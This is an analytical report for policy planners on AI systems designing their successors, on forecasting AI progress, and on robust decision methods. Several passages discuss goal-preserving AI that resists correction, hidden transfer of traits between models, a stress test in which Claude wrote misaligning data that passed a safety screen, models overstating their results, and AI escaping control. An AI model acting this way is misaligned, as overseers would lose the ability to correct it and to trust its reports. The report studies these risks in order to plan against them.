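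Engineers can recover a weaker guarantee by considering a fixed number of updates, running each for a fixed time, and accepting one that scores higher than the current system. This guarantee covers only the score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score but lowers the system's true quality. For example, each new version of a hospital's AI system might do better on a thousand recorded cases that the supplier uses for testing, but worse with patients unlike any of them. After ten such updates, the system would be more dangerous even though its test score had risen each time.

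In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring every self-modification to come with a proof that the system still has certain properties. This should work best for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as a maximum drug dose. Honesty with doctors is much harder to define.

### Would the designer protect its goals?

An AI may have its own reason to ensure that the successor it designs shares its goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will tend to preserve their goals unless someone prevents it. A system that pursues a goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. For the same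 reason, the robot would see little use in building a successor that preferred checkers, however capable that successor was.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro lists three unusual cases in which a system might change its goals: if they referred to the contents of its own memory, if storing them took up too much space, or if adopting a taste for revenge, and making this known, would deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a system facing destruction might accept new goals that kept part of the old ones.

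If Omohundro is right, a system that cared about patients would work hard to make its successor care about them, perhaps more skilfully than human engineers could. That is the strongest reason for optimism about AI that designs AI. But a system that had learned to reduce recorded waiting times rather than actual ones would have just as much reason to pass on that goal, and to obstruct engineers who tried to correct it. Omohundro himself warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being switched off, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

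The argument also assumes that systems have stable goals that guide everything they do. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to develop such goals, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and leave a system open to exploitation. Today's models are less consistent. A model told to raise its successor's test scores may do so without trying to pass on any goal of its own.

An AI system that tried to set its successor's goals might fail, because it would face the same problem as human developers, who can't yet reliably make a trained model pursue the goals they intended. A more capable system might solve that problem, or it might see how hard the problem is and decline to build a successor.

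### Ten generations

Small risks add up over a long line of successors. Suppose the ministry wants hospital AI to tell doctors when it is unsure, and each successor has a 95% chance of keeping this property. If the chances are independent and a lost property is never restored, the chance that the property survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If developers add a check that catches four in five failures, and repair everything it catches, the chance of an unnoticed loss falls from 5% to 1% per generation. The chance of getting through ten generations without an unnoticed loss is then about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

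This improvement depends on the checker not having the same flaws as the successor, which it may have if the same designer built both. Suppose the checker cannot detect half of all failures. If it catches four-fifths of the other half, it catches 40% of the total, which leaves a 3% chance of loss per generation and a 74% chance of surviving ten generations. If the checker shares every flaw, the chance of surviving ten falls back to 60%, but the ministry may feel safer than it did without a checker because it has ten clean reports.

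If the checker compares each system only with the one before, a loss that it misses once becomes the new standard. Comparing each system with the original requirement gives the checker another chance to catch the loss in every generation. If each new chance were as good as the first, about 99% of lines of successors would have the property at the tenth generation. In practice, a fault that escapes a test once will often escape it again. If it always did, the figure would stay at 90%.

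The 95% in this example is invented because nobody has measured the real figure, and a long record of success would do little to establish it. After ten successions without a loss, a developer could be 95% confident only that the chance of loss is below about 26% per generation. A 99% chance of getting through ten generations without a loss requires a loss rate of about one in a thousand per generation. To show that with the same confidence from the record alone, a developer would need about 3,000 successions without a loss, and no developer will have that many.

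### What one model passes to the next

Experiments on how traits pass between models are therefore more useful than waiting for a track record. Developers already train new models on text written by older ones, and Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that such text can carry traits it never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up entirely of properly formatted numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it often says cats when someone asks for its favourite animal. An inspector could not detect this preference by searching the training data for mentions of cats, because the data contains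 only numbers.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed this result, but the effect's strength varied with the trait, task and model, and one model didn't show it at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's. Skills can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers got better at it, but remained far worse than the teacher.

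Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, which saves computing by adjusting a small add-on, and not when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50% when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training, but in only 13% without that instruction. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model even when all the weights were trained, so Nief and colleagues' result may not hold everywhere.

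Studies also disagree about whether teacher and student must be related for traits to pass between them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the two had to share a base model, the starting point from which developers train different versions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students from two model families, each on numbers from the other family, and found no transfer in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that teacher and student can differ in their starting weights, training data, size and design. The disagreement is less sharp when effect sizes are considered. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student from the teacher's own family named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from another family, trained on the same million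 number sequences, did so in a few percent. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

A successor that starts from its designer's base model and learns from its designer's writing is close to the case where transfer is strongest. So is a checker built the same way, which makes the pessimistic versions of the ten-generation calculation more plausible. But a fondness for cats is a toy trait, and these experiments don't show that a trait like recklessness would spread through ordinary training data at commercial scale.

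#### Deliberate corruption and deliberate repair

An AI could also deliberately corrupt the successor it designs. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which researchers told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a safety screen, and let it practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. Because Claude was following instructions, the experiment shows that an AI designer could do this, but not that it is likely to. It also shows that a company can't rely on screening training data if the AI writing the data can keep trying.

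Other work supports a more hopeful view. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that repaired faults in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, measured the result on safety tests and tried again. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored close to the released version on ten known failures. The repair used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than developers of openly available models have reported using for this stage of training.

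This is direct evidence that an AI system can make another one better behaved, at least where people have already named the fault and built a test for it. If nobody has noticed a fault, the agents have no test to improve on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the company didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model would probably undergo before it became the basis for a successor. The paper also examines whether the agents cheat, for instance by secretly using test data in a way that an automated review fails to catch.

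### When research feeds on itself

The number of AI generations that fit into the ministry's ten-year plan depends on whether AI research speeds itself up. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether the gains would grow or shrink from one machine to the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce that question to a single number. They consider a case in which AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from better software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

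In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, which would mean infinite progress within eight months. Physical limits would slow the real process before then, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

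The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Each software doubling therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the work needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this ratio is less than 1 and research speeds up. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

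| r | First five doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About four and a half years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Ten months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Under twelve weeks |

Suppose each doubling produces a new system and a proper safety check takes two weeks. If r is 3, the third system is ready before anyone could finish checking the second. If r is 0.7, checkers have more time for each new system, but systems that could already do all AI research would still improve roughly thirtyfold in the first year.

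Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, the most relevant field with good data, they cite an estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) from the research group Epoch AI. Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. These figures leave out gains in what models can do and improvements added after the main training, so Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to roughly 1 to 4.

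The measured range for image recognition includes both outcomes, and much of the case for acceleration depends on the upward adjustments, which are rough judgements. The data also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. If their discoveries depended on that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion. The other is that training a new model can take months, however quickly its designers think. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it, since better software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training. A more detailed follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, looks at how large the initial speed-up would be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It relies heavily on the same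 estimates of r, so it doesn't support them independently.

### How much AI research AI does now

This feedback reaches full strength only when AI does all the research, because until then people limit the pace. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders should treat it as rough. Citing a securities filing, Infobae (2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

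Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code too, but that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless much changed in a few weeks or the term was used loosely in the interview.

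AI can write nearly all the code while research speeds up only a little. If AI does 26% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project takes 0.74 + 0.026 = 0.766 of the original time, so it runs about 1.3 times as fast. If AI's share rises to 90%, the project runs about 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining tenth of the work takes up more than half the time. A ministry that tracks the share of code written by AI would therefore see little change in that number just as research began to accelerate sharply. It would learn more by tracking the tasks that still need people.

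One of those tasks is inventing new methods, which Epoch AI tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups. A supervisor who read only those write-ups would have overestimated how automated AI research was and approved weaker methods for the next system.

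## Which forecasts a plan can rest on

A ministry has to assume something about the pace of AI progress to set its budget, but its advisers will keep disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. Some other forecasts are much safer to plan on, such as how much computing power AI companies will have in two years.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate six kinds of evidence about the pace of AI progress.

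| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Better AI needs it, but it doesn't guarantee better AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong in either direction |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over |
| Scaling laws | Medium | They may fail if training methods or tests change |
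| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Forecasters have no track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Effects on GDP and jobs | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread through the economy |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, so "high" doesn't mean that it predicts the arrival of AGI accurately. They are also judgements, with no calculation behind them. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

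Computing power rates high because it depends on physical things that companies must order and build well in advance. The amount used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, but the exact rate is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite a central estimate of 4.5-fold growth a year, but the 90% range for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8. Over three years, the low end would multiply computing power by about 3 and the high end by about 1,600. They also expect limits on electricity and other inputs to stop training runs from growing after roughly another 10,000-fold increase. At 4.5-fold a year, that increase would take about six years, so the most dependable trend in the table could end within the ministry's ten-year plan.

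Companies' spending on AI is some evidence that they believe their own forecasts, but it doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. Large technology firms planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. But the firms that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and a firm that doubts AGI is close may still spend heavily because it fears that a rival will get there first.

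Scaling laws describe how a model's error at predicting text falls as developers add computing power and data. Each doubling cuts the error by about the same fraction, and the pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. They get only a medium rating because planners care about abilities, which don't follow simply from the error. Suppose an attack on a power grid takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its success on each step rises smoothly to 95%, it completes the attack about 60% of the time, which would look like a sudden jump to anyone who counted only successful attacks. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparent leaps in real tests disappeared once researchers used a finer measure than right or wrong.

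Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rate low for reliability, partly because the models behind them are very sensitive to their assumptions. One influential model compares AI's computing power with the human brain's, and estimates for the brain vary by orders of magnitude. Forecasting GDP and jobs also requires predicting how quickly organisations will put AI's capabilities to use.

There is some reason to doubt the "high" rating for the movement of forecasts. Surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and this agreement would be strong evidence if the sources were independent. But the people behind them often read each other's work, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks can produce shared errors.

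### Why nobody can score an AGI forecaster

We can judge a weather forecaster by taking all the days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. If about seven in ten were, her forecasts are well calibrated. We can't do this for forecasts of AGI, which will arrive only once and hasn't arrived yet.

The record of older AGI predictions is poor. An analysis of 95 of them, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Recent forecasts break that pattern, although this doesn't show that they are accurate. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date was about 2070 in 2020, or 50 years away. By early 2026 it was about 2033, or seven years away.

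It is also unclear whose judgement planners should rely on. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no forecasting record, while "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records, may know little about AI.

Questions that resolve sooner can provide a partial record of forecasters' accuracy. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only about 30%. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If AI solves one by then, a forecast of 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't, they score about 0.66 and 0.09. Either way, one result is little evidence of who will be right about AGI.

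Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips improved. Chip companies then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract the money and staff that bring it closer. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If the ministry predicts attacks on power stations and pays for repairs that prevent them, its forecast will look wrong because people acted on it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how events would differ under different policies. The ministry could ask for the chance of a successful attack with and without the repairs.

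### When forecasts came due

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on four tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters also gave ranges, and both results fell in the far tails of those ranges. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four tests, which used images altered to fool the system.

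Some of the error on MATH was bad luck with timing. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the highest score was about 7%, so the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

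Later forecasts were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 and those on Metaculus were close on both MATH and MMLU, although Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was right or fairly close on tests of AI research, advanced mathematics, computer use and software repair. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, the ability governments most need to anticipate. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters overlooked existing trends, while others overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

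Scores on harder tests have also risen quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% in the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 37%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found developers often report results from non-standard prompts, while outside testers often get much lower scores. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard in 2025 also differed substantially from the one it released. A forecast therefore needs to specify the setup as well as the test.

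The ministry shouldn't be reassured when models fail a test today, because they may pass it before the next budget. It also shouldn't treat a high score as proof that AI can do the job the test imitates, because models may have seen some of the questions in training, or developers may have tuned the models to the test.

### The latest dates

The newest forecasts come from two founders of Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Shane Legg. Legg's provisional estimate is a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). RAND Europe (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

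| Source | Date of forecast | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | 2050 for the median expert, if AGI arrives this century | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost |
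| Metaculus | Early 2026 | About 2033 | AI meets the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions |
| RAND Europe | December 2025 | 2030 to 2040, or earlier | AI matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work |
| Survey of AI researchers | October 2023 | Even odds by 2047 | AI can do every task better than people |

The definitions explain part of the spread, but experts with the same definition and the same data still disagree. Legg and Hassabis know more than most outsiders about what their company is building, but they benefit if investors and recruits believe that AGI is near. The survey of researchers is older than its 2025 publication date suggests, because they answered it in 2023.

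The direction in which forecasts are moving is clearer than the date. The researchers' median moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some forecasts have moved later, including that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027* and changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers rapidly rising AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

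None of these forecasts rules out AGI within the ministry's ten years, but none is firm enough to justify spending the whole £10 billion on a plan that assumes a single arrival date.

### A century in a decade

People who agree on a date for AGI could still disagree about how fast the rest of society would change afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

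Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. This was because models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, and the computing power companies had to run them on was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

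More effort doesn't produce progress in proportion, so they use a formula from growth economics:

*growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4*

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that sixteen times the effort yields only eight times the progress. The power of 2.4 reflects that people make the easy discoveries first. Once technology has doubled, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate.

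With these numbers, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI research doesn't speed itself up. Research effort in that scenario still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, and produces more than 300 years of progress.

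An obvious objection is that thinking is only part of research. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine didn't, and that AI could design much more informative experiments. But their result depends heavily on the formula they use. In a footnote they try a version where extra researchers help less and less because so much of the work consists of waiting for experiments. The same ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only slightly more than tenfold, even if discoveries never get harder, and they accept that the case "no longer seems clear". A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page similarly argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated AI research.

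MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern about institutions would still apply if progress fell short of the full century. Technology could speed up while people still needed the same time to read, argue and vote. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. At ten times today's pace, technology would change as much during a twelve-week public consultation by the ministry as it now does in more than two years.

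Some evidence from 2026 supports them. OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough, covered by 80,000 Hours, fits their expectation that fields based on reasoning will speed up first. The International AI Safety Report needed two interim updates in late 2025, before its February 2026 edition, because AI was changing too fast for an annual schedule. But neither is evidence that medicine, energy or manufacturing is speeding up.

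### How fast organisations can change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish inventing a new ability from building products on it, and from diffusion, in which people adopt those products and change how they work. For example, a model may learn to read scans as well as a radiologist. A supplier then has to turn it into a product that works with hospital records, and the hospital has to train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its clinics. Patients may not see shorter waits until all this is done.

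Electricity followed a similar path: productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users in two months, but opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital to use AI. People who expect fast change reply that very capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help organisations to adopt it.

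Unreliability also slows adoption. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a human professional would need. In December 2025 the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The figure had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach 40 hours around September 2027. But few hospitals could use a system that fails half the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

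Most of the data on jobs from early 2026 fit the slow view. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* summarised the writer Derek Thompson's reasons for agreeing with them about jobs: GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study from the same month, summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI productivity and uptake in firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), found little evidence of falling demand for workers in jobs exposed to AI. But productivity may be starting to change. Imas had said in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, but in March 2026 he wrote that revised American data showed signs of them.

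These figures can't settle the dispute, because small effects today are compatible with large ones later. Electricity had little measurable effect for decades before it transformed industry. Sarma and colleagues also note that a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

It is hard to say what would change either side's mind. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, but people could argue for years about whether today's agents qualify. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They were less impressed by Google's announcement in May that its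 agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released it or the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal group can use a new hacking tool without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals, especially states, to match the leading systems within months. The ministry could therefore accept everything they say about jobs and still have very little time to protect its power stations.

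### Three futures

The two sides disagree mainly about speed. The ministry also needs to know whether people could correct their mistakes along the way. Together, these two questions give it three futures to plan for.

In the slow future, AI keeps improving, but research runs into bottlenecks and organisations take years to change. Hospitals add AI one department at a time, and by 2036 most departments use it. Inspectors find faults in one hospital's system before other hospitals copy it. Some workers lose their jobs, but the government has time to identify them and respond. This future isn't safe, because attackers can still move quickly, but a country usually has time to learn from one attack before a much worse one.

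The fast but correctable future could begin with AI taking over most AI research around 2029. New systems would arrive faster than regulators could assess them, and one year would bring as much technological change as several ordinary years. The government would make serious mistakes, such as letting hospitals adopt a system that harms patients, or responding to job losses a year too late. But people could still switch systems off, go back to older ones and compensate those who were harmed. Staff who know how to run a hospital without AI would be very valuable.

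The fast future with irreversible errors could start in the same year and move at the same speed, but at least one mistake would be permanent. AI systems might escape human control, a small group might use them to seize power permanently, or someone might release an engineered disease that kills a large part of the population. Better compensation schemes and faster inspections afterwards would not undo any of these.

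A more accurate AGI date would help the ministry tell the slow future from the fast ones, but it wouldn't show whether a fast future could be corrected. That depends on which dangerous capabilities appear, who has them, and whether AI systems and their successors keep accepting correction. Forecasters have even less of a track record on those questions than on dates, and the ministry's advisers would disagree widely about how probable each of the three futures is.

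## Comparing plans when the probabilities are disputed

The ministry can compare its plans even if its advisers never agree on how likely the slow, correctable and irreversible futures are. It can start with the plans rather than the probabilities, find the futures in which each plan fails, and ask how likely those futures would have to be to change its choice. Advisers who disagree about the future sometimes favour the same plan.

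Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 as a method for finding a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably well in many plausible futures, even if it is best in none.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

An RDM study begins with the people involved listing what they want, what they could do, what they don't know, and how they think these are connected. The ministry wants hospitals and power stations to keep running, and people to remain able to correct AI. It could pay for repairs, inspectors or emergency powers. It doesn't know how much AI research will speed up or whether successors will accept correction. The connections go into a computer model, which might compare the months it takes to repair a power grid with the months before criminals have a tool that can attack it.

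Analysts then run the model many times on different assumptions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert that compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and both together. Many of the model's inputs were uncertain, such as how strongly higher energy prices slow economic growth, so Robalino and Lempert gave them plausible ranges. There were too many combinations to run them all, and they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that could represent the rest. Each combination is one possible future, with no probability assigned to it.

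Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common. Helgeson describes a study of water supply in southern California that did this with a technique called scenario discovery. The study had 24 plans and 16 uncertain inputs, and it sampled 500 possible futures. It took the plan that looked best on the state's demand projections and counted it as failing in any future where another plan beat it by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for a short description of the failures and found two groups. In one, demand grew quickly and the plan included too little construction. In the other, demand levelled off and money had gone on water that nobody needed. Three of the 16 inputs, including population growth, were enough to describe both groups.

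The two groups contained only 75% of the failures, and more than a third of the futures inside them weren't failures. The analysts accepted this imprecision because officials can remember and argue about two situations, but not 500. The ministry might similarly find that its defences fail when new systems arrive less than six months apart and successors resist correction.

Once planners know where a plan fails, they can revise it and test it again. If the ministry finds that its defences fail mainly when mistakes are permanent, it might add a tested means of halting AI development. The revised plan will also fail in some cases, for instance if the order to halt comes too late, and these may suggest another revision.

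Finally, the analysts compare the surviving plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Using this measure, Robalino and Lempert found that the tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone if two things were at least moderately likely: that climate change would do serious damage, and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about how people learn about new technologies and how costs fall as they spread. Readers could therefore choose a policy using their own estimates of these probabilities, and those who thought both unlikely had reason to prefer the tax alone.

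RDM is harder to apply to AI than to water or energy because nobody has as good a model of AI. Robalino and Lempert could require their model to reproduce fifty years of economic history. The ministry has no historical record of AI systems designing their successors, so it can use simulations to work out what follows from its assumptions, but it can do very little to test the assumptions themselves.

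### Four rules and one table

Suppose the ministry's analysts have reduced their simulations to the three futures and four plans. The first plan is for the ministry to wait and keep its money until it knows more. The second is to build resilience by repairing power stations, training inspectors and keeping enough staff for hospitals to work without AI. The third, the halt-ready plan, adds a tested way to halt AI development to the second. The fourth is for the government to halt development now.

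The scores are invented and run from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. Halting now scores about the same in every future because it always gives up most of AI's benefits.

| Plan | Slow | Correctable | Irreversible | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Build resilience | 90 | 75 | 10 | 82 | 10 | 50 |
| Resilience plus a tested means of halting | 80 | 70 | 50 | 76 | 50 | 20 |
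| Halt now | 55 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

Standard decision theory uses expected value, which weights each score by the probability of that future and adds the results. If an adviser puts the slow future at 70%, the correctable one at 25% and the irreversible one at 5%, resilience has an expected value of 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.05 × 10 = 82.25. This is the highest total, though waiting is only about two points behind.

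The maximin rule is to choose the plan whose worst score is highest, regardless of the probabilities. This favours halting now, which never scores below 55. But only the worst scores count, so the rule would still favour halting now if the halt-ready plan scored 100 in both the slow and the correctable futures, because its worst score would still be 50.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities. A plan's regret in each future is how far it scores below the best plan there, and the rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in the three futures are 100, 75 and 60. The halt-ready plan falls short of these by 20, 5 and 10, so its largest regret is 20. Resilience alone has no regret in the correctable future but a regret of 50 in the irreversible one. Minimax regret chooses the halt-ready plan, even though it isn't the best plan in any of the three futures.

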